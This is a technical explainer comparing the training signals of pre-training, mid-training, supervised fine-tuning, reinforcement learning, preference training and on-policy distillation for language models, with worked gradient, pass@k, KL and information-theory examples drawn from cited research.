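# How pre-training, mid-training and post-training differ in the training signal they give a language model

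## The three stages of training and the two ways of scoring text

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers train it in three stages. Pre-training, the first and longest, uses trillions of words of web pages, books, papers and code. Mid-training is shorter and uses selected material, typically mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions, or a reasoner that works through a problem at length before it answers.

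Both the data and what gets scored change across the stages of training. In pre-training, and usually in mid-training, the training procedure takes an existing text and checks how much probability the model gave to each actual next piece of it. This is called next-token prediction. Late in post-training, the model writes a complete response and the procedure gives the whole response one score. This is called whole-response grading. The score is the training signal, which determines which way the procedure changes the model.

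### Tokens and probabilities

A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a model reads and writes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that a token in OpenAI's GPT-3 averaged about 0.7 words. Common words are usually one token, while rare words and long numbers break into several.

Given "The capital of France is", a model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to one. It might give most of the probability to "Paris", a little to "a" and "located", and a tiny amount to each of the thousands of other tokens. To write, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Because each draw is random, the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Training adjusts the model's parameters,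 the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to make some continuations more likely and others less likely.

### One question at each stage

Take the question "What is 17 x 24?", whose answer is 408.

In pre-training, the line appears on a web page, perhaps in a school quiz with the answers printed underneath. The procedure treats it like any other text. It scores the model's prediction of "What", then "is", then "17", and continues through the answer and whatever follows, which may be another quiz question or an advertisement. If the page wrongly gives the answer as 406, training makes the model more likely to predict 406.

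Even so, this signal can teach some arithmetic. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict 300 billion tokens of mostly web text, on 2,000 random two-digit multiplications such as "What is 24 times 42?". It got 19.8% exactly right from the question alone and 29.2% when the prompt included solved examples. The examples changed none of the model's parameters, so some of the initial errors came from failing to identify the task. To check whether GPT-3 had memorised its sums, the researchers searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found 17. This is evidence against memorised addition, but weaker evidence against memorised multiplication. There are only ten thousand pairs of numbers below 100, compared with a million below 1,000, so a web crawl could contain a far larger share of the two-digit problems.

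Mid-training keeps the same scoring but changes the text. The question now appears with a worked solution: split 24 into 20 and 4, multiply 17 by 20 to get 340 and by 4 to get 68, then add them to get 408. The model has to predict the tokens in every step, so it practises the steps as well as the result. This can greatly change how a model writes. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power* describes base models that gave terse answers to mathematics problems but wrote out their reasoning after mid-training. Granite-3.3-8B went from 120 tokens per response to 2,254, and from solving 16.9% of the problems to 75.5%. Nemotron-H-8B's responses also grew, to about four times their previous length, but its pass rate fell from 66.6% to 61.6%.

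Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first step of post-training. The question is now a user's prompt, followed by a good answer that a person or another model wrote, such as "17 x 24 = 408" with a line of explanation. SFT uses the same signal as pre-training, next-token prediction, but scores only the answer. The model therefore learns to respond to a user's prompt but isn't trained to write quiz questions.

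Reinforcement learning (RL) gives the model no example answer. The model answers the question many times, and a check compares each final number with 408. Responses that score above the average for that question become more likely, and those below it less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run with 16 responses per question, one reward for a correct final answer and another for following the required format. The run did not reward the reasoning itself. If 4 of the 16 responses reach 408, all four become more likely, even one that got there through two mistakes that cancelled out. If none reach 408, the answer check has nothing to reinforce. Prediction avoids this problem because the page or the worked solution supplies the right answer, whether or not the model could have found it.

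### The stages in a real model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), for example, documents every stage of training for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and mid-training used 100 billion. Training on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, extended the length of text that the model can handle. The model at this point, before post-training, is called the base model.

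A base model in this sense has already been through mid-training. Olmo 3's mid-training data included instructions and traces of step-by-step thinking, so an experiment that starts "from the base model" may start from a model trained on much more than ordinary web text. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) give a working definition of mid-training as a phase that uses more specialised data, still mixed with general text, and is longer than fine-tuning but shorter than pre-training. They add that the term has no standard definition, and developers do set its boundaries differently. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define it more by purpose, as a bridge between pre-training and post-training that strengthens mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long texts while keeping general competence.

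Post-training for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 began with SFT, followed by preference training and then RL. Preference training uses pairs of responses in which a person or another model judged one better. The RL stage mostly used verifiable rewards, which are computed by a check, such as whether a final answer is correct or a program passes its tests. On a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, training the larger model took about 47 days up to the base model and about 9 days for post-training, including repeated runs of the same stage to find good settings.

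### Pass@1 and pass@k

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, researchers often let it try a question many times. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took the measure over from earlier work and applied it to Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs. They print three sample problems on which a single attempt by Codex succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If attempts are independent, the chances grow like this:

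| Attempts | Easy problem | Middling problem | Hard problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 17% | 0.5% | 36% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 84% | 5% | 63% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 39% | 80% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99% | almost 100% |

On the full test of 164 programming problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100.

The gap between the two figures makes the measure useful for comparing stages. Suppose further training lifts the middling problem from 17% to 90%. Average pass@1 rises from 36% to 60%, while pass@100 stays the same because 100 attempts already solved that problem. Researchers call this sharpening, meaning that the model has become more reliable at something it could already do. Expansion also raises pass@k at large k, most clearly when the trained model solves a problem that the earlier model never solves in any number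 of attempts.

Whether a change looks like sharpening or expansion depends on k, however. If the success rate per attempt on the hard problem rises from 0.5% to 50%, the score at 100 attempts goes from 39% to nearly 100%, which looks like expansion. At 1,000 attempts the score was already close to 100%, so the same change looks like sharpening. The sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the program draws less likely tokens, matters too. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for 100, so a comparison at one fixed setting can favor one of the models.

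### From GPT-3 to verifiable rewards

GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, and users prompted it by writing a text whose natural continuation was what they wanted. Two years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in three steps. First, contractors wrote example responses, and SFT on about 13,000 prompts taught GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which response people would prefer. Finally, RL made responses that the reward model scored highly more likely. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters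 to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. Ouyang and colleagues also noted that GPT-3 could already do tasks such as summarising code, given more careful prompting.

The reward used in RL changed from September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with large-scale RL to reason at length before answering. It solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a US mathematics competition, in its 2024 edition, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o, though comparing two different models doesn't isolate what RL contributed. *Tulu 3* (2024) named the open version of the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and replaced the reward model with a checking function. *DeepSeek-R1* gave a cleaner measurement of RL's effect in January 2025. Its R1-Zero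 model was trained with RL directly from the base model, without SFT, and its pass@1 on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished R1 brought SFT back, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. Mid-training got its name in the same period. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024, but OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) had already used it that April. An OpenAI job listing, *Research Scientist, Mid-training*, lists activities for the team that are "classically associated with both pre-training and post-training".

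### The simple picture

The first half of that history suggests that prediction gives a model its knowledge and grading gives it its behaviour. In the talk *The Base Model is Dead*, Singh (2026), the pre-training lead at the company Arcee AI, describes this as the older view in the field. On this view, pre-training limited what a model could do, and post-training taught it to bring out what it already knew. Zhou and colleagues (2023) put forward the best-known written version, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment, their word for the later training, teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people.

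InstructGPT fits this view well, but R1-Zero seems to fit it badly, since a fivefold gain in competition mathematics is hard to describe as a change of format. A defender of the view can reply that the base model already solved 15.6% of the problems on the first attempt and might have solved many more in a hundred attempts, so RL only made it reliable. Experiments can check this claim by measuring pass@k.

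*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that the hypothesis doesn't precisely define "knowledge" or "capabilities", so its supporters cite different kinds of evidence: how few examples a model needs, how few parameters have to change, or how much a prompt alone can do. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found that reasoning kept improving as fine-tuning examples were added, and that suitable post-training made models better at taking in new knowledge. It called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Represented but misread* (2026) found that the hypothesis held for how a model represents a text, but not for the model as a whole. Post-training changed early layers and how the model draws on the text when given a question, and these changes affected the quality of the model's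 judgments.

The hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues divides training by stage, separating pre-training from what comes later, whereas the simple picture divides it by signal, separating prediction from grading. SFT is grouped with the later stages in the first division and with prediction in the second. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that neither division is the important one. Good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviours it would never have produced on its own, and RL that stays close to its starting model may only amplify what was already there.

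As a claim about signals, the simple picture can fail in two ways. First, grading might add abilities. The evidence for this would be problems that a model solves after RL but that its base model fails to solve even in a very large number of attempts. Second, prediction might shape behaviour. The first step of InstructGPT suggests that it does, since it trained GPT-3 to follow instructions by predicting the tokens of example responses.

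## Loss functions for prediction, grading and supervised fine-tuning

Whether grading can add abilities and whether prediction can shape behaviour depends partly on what each signal does to a model in one training step. Both signals act on the probabilities the model gives to the next token, so their steps are easy to compare numerically.

A loss is a number that training is designed to reduce. Its gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest, so training takes a small step in the opposite direction. When the number is a reward, which training is designed to increase, the step follows the gradient instead.

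### The prediction step

Suppose a model has read the question "What is 17 x 24?" and is about to write the first word of a solution. To keep the arithmetic small, give it a vocabulary of three tokens: "Multiply" with probability 0.7, "Split" with 0.2 and "Round" with 0.1. The worked solution in the training text begins "Split 24 into 20 and 4", so the actual next token is "Split". Next-token prediction uses the cross-entropy loss:

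loss = −log P(actual token)

With natural logarithms this is −log 0.2, or 1.61. If the model had given "Split" a probability of 0.7, the loss would have been 0.36, and at a probability of 1 it would have been zero.

Inside the model every token has a raw score, called a logit. The program turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits then takes a simple form:

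gradient = probabilities − actual token

Here "actual token" stands for a list with a 1 in the place of that token and zeros elsewhere. In the example, the gradient is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). Training moves the logits in the opposite direction, so it raises the logit of "Split" by 0.8 times the step size and lowers those of "Multiply" and "Round" by 0.7 and 0.1 times the step size. A step size of 0.1 raises the probability of "Split" from 20% to 22.4% and lowers that of "Multiply" from 70% to 67.4%.

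A real training step changes the parameters that produce the logits, so it also affects what the model writes in other contexts. But backpropagation works the same way wherever the gradient came from, so any difference between prediction and grading must be in these three numbers or in the choice of text that produced them.

Over many texts, the steps average to each token's frequency in the text minus the probability the model gives it, so the average is zero when the two are equal. If 60% of the solutions in the training data open with "Split", prediction moves the model's probability of opening with "Split" towards 0.6 and no further.

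### The grading step

In RL, a check gives each response y that the model writes a reward R(y). Training tries to raise the expected reward, which is the average over everything the model might write:

expected reward = Σ P(y) R(y)

The check may be a program that compares two numbers, and it has no gradient. P(y) does have one, and a line of calculus, ∇P = P ∇log P, makes it usable:

∇(expected reward) = Σ P(y) R(y) ∇log P(y)

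The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so a trainer can estimate it by sampling responses. This is the REINFORCE method, which Williams published in 1992. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) compare it with the supervised update and observe that most RL for language models looks like supervised learning on outputs the model itself generated.

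In practice trainers replace the reward with the advantage, which is how much better the response scored than the model's average on that prompt. At the output, each token in the response then contributes

step = advantage × (sampled token − probabilities)

Suppose the model sampled "Split" and the full response received an advantage of +1. The step is (−0.7, +0.8, −0.1), the same as in prediction when "Split" was the next token of the worked solution. With an advantage of −1, every sign flips. At the same step size, "Split" falls from 20% to 17.8% and "Round" from 10% to 9.7%, while "Multiply" rises to 72.4%. A penalty lowers a token's probability without identifying a better token, so the probability goes to whatever the model already favoured.

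Subtracting the average score does not change the expected update, because steps with equal advantages cancel on average. If every response had an advantage of +1, the logit of "Multiply" would rise by 0.3 in the 70% of cases where the model drew it and fall by 0.7 in the other 30%, for an average change of zero. The changes to the other two tokens' logits would also average zero. So RL changes the model on average only through differences between scores, and training by prediction on an unfiltered sample of the model's own current writing produces no average change.

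Now suppose that responses reach the correct answer, 408, if and only if they open with "Split". The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model opens with "Split" one time in five, so its success rate is 0.2 and the average step is 0.2 × (−0.7, +0.8, −0.1) = (−0.14, +0.16, −0.02). This step has the same direction as the prediction step but a fifth of its length.

### Advantages in a group of eight

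*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which much current RL for reasoning builds on. For each group of responses to the same question, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary.

If two of eight responses to the multiplication question are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The two large positive advantages and six small negative ones add to zero.

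If all eight responses are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. This happens in fewer than 1% of groups for a question that the model solves half the time, but in 66% of groups for one that it solves 5% of the time. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) used the recorded solve rates of Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, to calculate that 44% of groups of eight would provide no training signal. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and draws others in their place.

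The division by the standard deviation is more contentious. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that a very easy or very hard question can have a low standard deviation, and that dividing by a small number can make the gradients unstable. A lone correct response among 64, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, gets an advantage of 7.9. The variant Dr. GRPO drops the division, so the advantages in the group of eight would be +0.75 and −0.25, still a ratio of three to one in size. For a single question, the division therefore changes only the size of the step. But a model trains on many questions at once, so the division also changes how much each question contributes to the update.

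### One score for every token

The response in the three-token example was a single choice, but a real one may run to thousands of tokens, and *DeepSeekMath* gives all of them the same advantage. If a response splits 24 correctly, multiplies 17 by 20 correctly and then gets the final addition wrong, every token gets −0.58, including those in the correct steps. As Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* points out, a model trained this way doesn't learn where the mistake was. The problem of working out which tokens made the answer right or wrong is called credit assignment.

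*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) defines the exact credit each token deserves as the change it makes to the chance of ending up correct. Suppose the model starts with a 25% chance of solving the problem. The chance rises to 40% after the model splits 24 into 20 and 4, and to 50% after it gets 17 x 20 right. It then falls to 5% after a slip in 17 x 4, and to zero when the wrong final answer appears. The changes are +0.15, +0.10, −0.45 and −0.05, so the slip gets almost all the blame. The paper proves that the changes always add up to the reward minus the starting chance, which here is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

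Copying one score to every token still works on average, because good steps appear more often in correct responses. If both correct responses in the group of eight and two of the six wrong ones opened with "Split", the net push on that opening would be 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, or +2.3. An opening that appeared in one of the two correct responses and three of the six wrong ones would get a net push of zero. The shared score adds noise, so training needs more samples.

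Some methods give finer scores. PPO, an older RL method, trains a second network to estimate how well a response is going at each token. *DeepSeekMath* describes another option, in which a separate reward model scores each reasoning step and each token receives the sum of the scores from the steps that follow. In a comparison on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, step scores did better than final scores. Both approaches depend on a learned model, which can be wrong in ways that a check of the final answer can't.

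### Matching a text and judging a text

A common way to put the contrast is that prediction is "only" about the next token, while grading looks at the whole response. The mathematics doesn't support this. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the logarithms add up:

log P(text) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + …

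If a four-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the model gives the whole answer a probability of 0.18. The four token losses add to 1.71, which is −log 0.18, so lowering the sum of the token losses makes the whole text more likely. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) therefore writes the gradients for supervised fine-tuning and RL in terms of complete responses. The supervised fine-tuning gradient that raises the example's probability is the average of ∇log P(y) over example responses, while the RL gradient is the average of R(y) ∇log P(y) over the model's own responses, where R(y) is the reward.

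Prediction rewards a model for assigning high probability to a given text, while grading rewards it for the quality of its answer. "The product is 408" is as good an answer as "17 x 24 = 408", but if the text contains only one of them, training on prediction takes probability away from the other. Prediction also counts every token equally, so one badly predicted digit in a solution of a hundred tokens barely changes the average loss, even though it makes the answer wrong. A check on the final answer would accept either wording but reject an answer with a wrong digit.

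The two also differ when the text is mistaken. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers on the subject, as matching human text would lead it to do.

The other large difference between prediction and RL is who wrote the text before each token. In prediction, the model always continues someone else's text. For example, it practises the third step of a solution after two steps that the author wrote. In RL, it continues its own text, including its mistakes, and a response that makes a mistake and then corrects it can earn the full reward. Prediction can also teach a model to correct mistakes, but only if the training text contains examples of this.

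### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT applies the prediction loss to the response alone. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that operates apps through their screens, gives the formula in its usual form:

loss = −Σ log P(response token | prompt, earlier response tokens)

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model reads the prompt but the loss leaves it out, which practitioners call masking. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores the mask as a weight on each token. Every token of a pre-training text has weight 1, while in an SFT example the prompt tokens have weight 0 and the response tokens have weight 1.

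SFT therefore differs from pre-training mostly in the choice of text. Someone judges the responses before training starts and keeps the good ones. *DeepSeekMath* writes the gradient of several post-training methods as ∇log P(token) times a coefficient. For SFT the coefficient is always 1, and "human selection" takes the place of the reward function. SFT can therefore be seen as a form of grading in which every selected response gets +1 and the rest are left out of training.

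*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following Qin and Springenberg, expresses this resemblance as an inequality. Suppose the examples are the correct responses of some fixed writer. The trained model's success rate is then an average over all the writer's responses, where each incorrect response counts as zero and each correct one counts as u, the model's probability for it divided by the writer's. Because u is at least 1 + log u for any positive u, replacing u with 1 + log u gives a lower bound on the success rate. Apart from constants, this bound is the average log-probability of the correct examples, which SFT maximises. The bound is tight when the model writes like the source of the examples and loosens as the two diverge, so a falling SFT loss then guarantees less about how often the model succeeds.

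### Training on a model's own correct responses

SFT is most closely linked to RL when the model writes the training examples itself. In rejection sampling, also called filtered SFT, practitioners have the model answer a question many times, discard the wrong responses and run SFT on the correct ones. Every training step is ordinary next-token prediction, but the method is also RL. Tajwar and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, and Davis and Recht published much the same argument a few months earlier.

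Call the model's success rate on a question S. It is the total probability of all the correct responses:

S = Σ P(y), over correct y

Now take the gradient of its logarithm, and use ∇P = P ∇log P again:

∇log S = ∇S / S = Σ [P(y) / S] ∇log P(y), over correct y

P(y) / S is the chance that the model wrote y, given that it wrote something correct, so the right-hand side is the average of ∇log P(y) over the model's correct responses. The gradient of the SFT loss on the filtered examples is the negative of that average. Because SFT minimizes the loss, a step of SFT on the model's own correct responses moves the model in the direction that raises log S fastest.

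Plain RL raises S instead of log S. Since ∇S equals S times ∇log S, the two steps point the same way for any one question and differ only in length, as they did in the three-token example, where the success rate was a fifth. Across many questions the difference decides where the effort goes. For large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation amounts to raising the arcsine of the square root of S. That puts GRPO between the other two on questions that the model usually fails, but it gives extra weight to very easy questions as well. Each method multiplies ∇S by a weight:

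| Success rate on the question | Plain RL | GRPO | SFT on own correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 25% | 1 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The last column applies when the trainer averages over the correct responses to each question, so that every question counts equally. If the trainer instead pools all the correct responses and weights them equally, the result is plain RL, because an easy question supplies more examples than a hard one.

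Tajwar and colleagues also connect the logarithm to pass@k. The series for log S is

log S = −[(1 − S) + (1 − S)²/2 + (1 − S)³/3 + …]

and (1 − S)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail. Raising log S therefore improves pass@k at every k at once, with a weight of 1/k, while plain RL works only on pass@1. With a limited number of attempts a trainer gets only the first terms of the series. A question that the model solves once in a thousand tries produces a correct response in 1.6% of groups of 16, and the other groups teach nothing.

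Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the weights to plain S, because the best model for a single question is the same under all three, and a flexible enough model trained to the end would answer everything correctly whichever it used. In practice, though, training stops long before that point. Tajwar and colleagues compared the methods on sorting ImageNet photographs into categories, a task where exact prediction training is also possible. Plain RL, with a reward for naming the right category, failed to make real progress from its low starting success rate. Their method, MaxRL, which raises log S as far as the number of samples allows, closely followed ordinary cross-entropy training once it had enough samples. They then trained two Qwen3 base models on mathematics and tested each on four benchmarks. MaxRL improved pass@k over the base model in seven of the eight cases, whereas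 GRPO did worse at large k. Some of the narrowing that people attribute to RL may therefore come from the weights on the questions.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that filtered SFT can't lower a model's success rate if the model exactly imitates its own successes. The proof assumes unlimited samples and a perfect fit, neither of which a real run has. Even under those assumptions, the model may hardly improve if success depends mostly on luck. In the paper's example, a policy picks evenly between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. After imitating its successes, it picks the first option 49.5% of the time and the second 50.5%, which raises its overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always picking the better option would give 50.5%. Luck doesn't affect whether a sum is verified as correct, because a given response is either right or wrong.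 It does affect human ratings, so filtered SFT is slow to learn a small preference from them.

Song and colleagues extend the derivation by holding the distribution of correct responses fixed during each update and treating it as another text to predict. Pre-training, mid-training, SFT and this form of RL then share one loss and differ only in the source of the text and the weight of each token. In their format, a correct RL response has a weight of 1 divided by the observed success rate, and a wrong one has a weight of zero. Each correct response in the group of eight therefore has a weight of 4.

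### Where the equivalence stops

Filtered SFT discards wrong responses. In expectation they add nothing, because the probabilities of a correct and a wrong response sum to one, so pushing down wrong responses has the same average gradient as pushing up correct ones. But real training samples only a few responses per problem, and the two gradients then differ. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems with eight responses each, once using only the correct responses and once using only the wrong ones. Pushing up correct responses raised pass@1 but left the model worse than its base beyond eight attempts. Pushing down wrong responses raised pass@1 about as much as full RL did and kept pass@256 at or above the base model's level.

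Zhu and colleagues' explanation follows from the single-token steps. Rewarding one sampled solution takes probability from everything else, including correct solutions that the model didn't sample. Penalising a solution returns probability to the alternatives in proportion to the probabilities the model already assigned them. They conclude that negative examples refine existing knowledge and don't introduce new behaviour. That fits their analysis of the gradient, although they measured pass@k only up to 256 attempts.

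Negative examples also make training on a fixed set of responses risky. The log-probability of a correct response cannot rise above zero, but that of a wrong response can fall without limit, so repeated updates on the same wrong responses can ruin the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that dropping the negative examples bounds the objective from above and makes training stable. This is one practical reason why SFT, which uses no negative examples, is less likely to go wrong.

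The equivalence also breaks when a person or a stronger model wrote the correct responses. SFT then fits that writer's successes, and Song and colleagues state that the result is generally no longer the gradient of the model's own success rate. Such text can contain solutions that the model would never have produced, which filtered sampling can't supply. Davis and Recht stress that no version of the algorithm makes progress if neither the model nor the engineer can generate a correct answer. But part of each training step on another writer's text teaches the model to copy that writer's habits, whether or not they help.

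Once training has changed a model, even its own earlier responses come from a slightly different model, and the steps with equal advantages no longer cancel exactly. The difference can be considerable when sampling and training run in parallel. In the system Song and colleagues built, the newest available responses came from copies of the model 12 to 44 updates old. PPO and GRPO correct for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. They also clip the ratio, so that there is no further gain from changing a token's probability once it has moved too far in the rewarded direction. With clipping, the loss is no longer a plain weighted prediction loss. *DeepSeekMath* tested the effect of never refreshing the samples by comparing filtered SFT on responses from the starting model with filtered SFT on responses from the current one. The two performed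 about equally early in training, but fresh responses gave clearly better results later.

### Two directions of KL divergence

RL often includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so it needs a measure of distance between two sets of probabilities. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(A‖B) = Σ A(y) log [A(y) / B(y)]

KL(A‖B) is zero when A and B are identical, and it isn't symmetric. It is averaged over text sampled from A, so it is large when A often generates text to which B assigns low probability.

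Prediction minimises KL(text‖model), usually called forward KL. Song and colleagues note that the prediction loss differs from this KL only by a constant, the inherent unpredictability of the text. The penalty in RL is KL(model‖reference), usually called reverse KL, which is averaged over what the model writes. Russo uses "reverse" for the opposite order when discussing an RL method, so the order inside the brackets is a safer guide than the name.

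Suppose a reference writes answer A 49.9% of the time, answer B 49.9% of the time and a piece of nonsense 0.2% of the time. Compare two imperfect copies:

| Copy | KL(reference‖copy) | KL(copy‖reference) |
|---|---|---|
| 98% A, 1% B, 1% nonsense | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| One third each | 0.39 | 1.44 |

Forward KL favours the copy that covers both good answers, even though it writes nonsense a third of the time. Reverse KL favours the copy that nearly always writes A and almost never B. This is a reason to expect pre-trained models to be broad and somewhat unreliable, and models after RL to be reliable and narrower. It is only a tendency, since a copy with enough capacity could match the reference exactly, which would make both KLs zero. The direction of the KL also doesn't neatly separate prediction from grading, because filtered SFT minimises a forward KL from the model's own correct responses,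 yet its first step is an RL step.

### Preference training

InstructGPT learned from people's preferences by using a reward model and then an RL run. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimization (DPO), which requires neither.

They start from the usual RL goal, which is to maximise the average reward minus β × KL(model‖reference), where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model for this goal has a known form. It takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the total is one. Read backwards, the formula says that the reward of a response equals β log [P(y) / P_ref(y)] plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. DPO also assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response depends on the difference between the two rewards, so the constant drops out. What remains is a loss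 on the preferred response w and the rejected response l:

loss = −log σ( β log [P(w) / P_ref(w)] − β log [P(l) / P_ref(l)] )

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The gradient raises log P(w) and lowers log P(l) by the same weight, which shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. At the start the model equals the reference, so the weight is σ(0), or 0.5. With β at 0.1, the weight falls to 0.39 once the preferred response has become ten times as likely as it was and the rejected one a tenth as likely. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

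DPO trains on a fixed set of texts without sampling, as SFT does, but it also compares whole responses and makes some of them less likely, as RL does. The model affects the loss only through the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The loss can therefore fall while both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one's log-probability falls more. The pairs usually come from the model as it stood after SFT, so they become less representative of what the model writes as training proceeds.

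### Who writes the text and how densely training scores it

In on-policy distillation, unlike the methods so far, the model writes the text and every token gets its own score. A student model writes a response, and a stronger teacher model computes the probability it would have given each token. Where the teacher's probability for a token is much lower than the student's, training lowers the student's. Jin, Min and colleagues, in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, describe the usual version as minimising reverse KL from student to teacher, and they found that it reduces the diversity of what the student writes. On-policy distillation gives the student detailed feedback on its own mistakes without a separate judge for each step, but it trains the student to match the teacher even where the teacher is wrong.

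| Training | Who wrote the text | How densely training scores it | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, and usually mid-training | Other people and programs | Every token | Match with the text |
| SFT | A chosen person or model | Every token of the response, none of the prompt | Match with a response that someone selected as good |
| SFT on own correct responses | The model, or a recent copy of it | One pass or fail per response, then every token of those that pass | Correctness, then match |
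| Preference training (DPO) | Usually the model as it stood after SFT | One comparison per pair of responses | Which response a judge preferred |
| RL with a final check | The current model, or a recent copy of it | One score per response, copied to every token | Correctness or quality of the whole response |
| On-policy distillation | The current model | Every token | Agreement with a teacher model |

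## How much information each signal carries, and how much a model needs

SFT and RL can push a model in the same direction, but their signals carry very different amounts of information. Next-token prediction compares the model's predictions with a text at every token, while a check of the final answer returns only "right" or "wrong" for a response that may run to thousands of tokens. Some argue from this difference that RL gets too little information and depends on the earlier stages for almost everything.

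### Bits per token and per response

Information theory measures a message by how surprising it is. Learning that an event of probability p happened gives −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin toss gives 1 bit and a one-in-1,024 event gives 10. The prediction loss is the same quantity measured in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. A model with a loss of 2 nats per token receives 2.9 bits from each token, so a text of 10,000 tokens carries up to about 29,000 bits.

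A pass-or-fail score on a response of the same length carries far less. If the model passes with probability p, the score gives on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The average information from a pass-or-fail result is highest, at 1 bit, when the pass rate is 50%. At a pass rate of 1%, the average is only 0.08 bits. A pass gives 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure gives only 0.014 bits because failure was almost certain. The average is also 0.08 bits at a pass rate of 99%.

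Toby Ord develops the argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Picking one token from a typical vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, and Ord estimates that a model gets about 3 bits per token once pre-training is well under way. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and 23,000 in a later one. If a model gets one score of at most one bit for more than 10,000 tokens, it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents that work through long software tasks, Ord guesses a million tokens per score.

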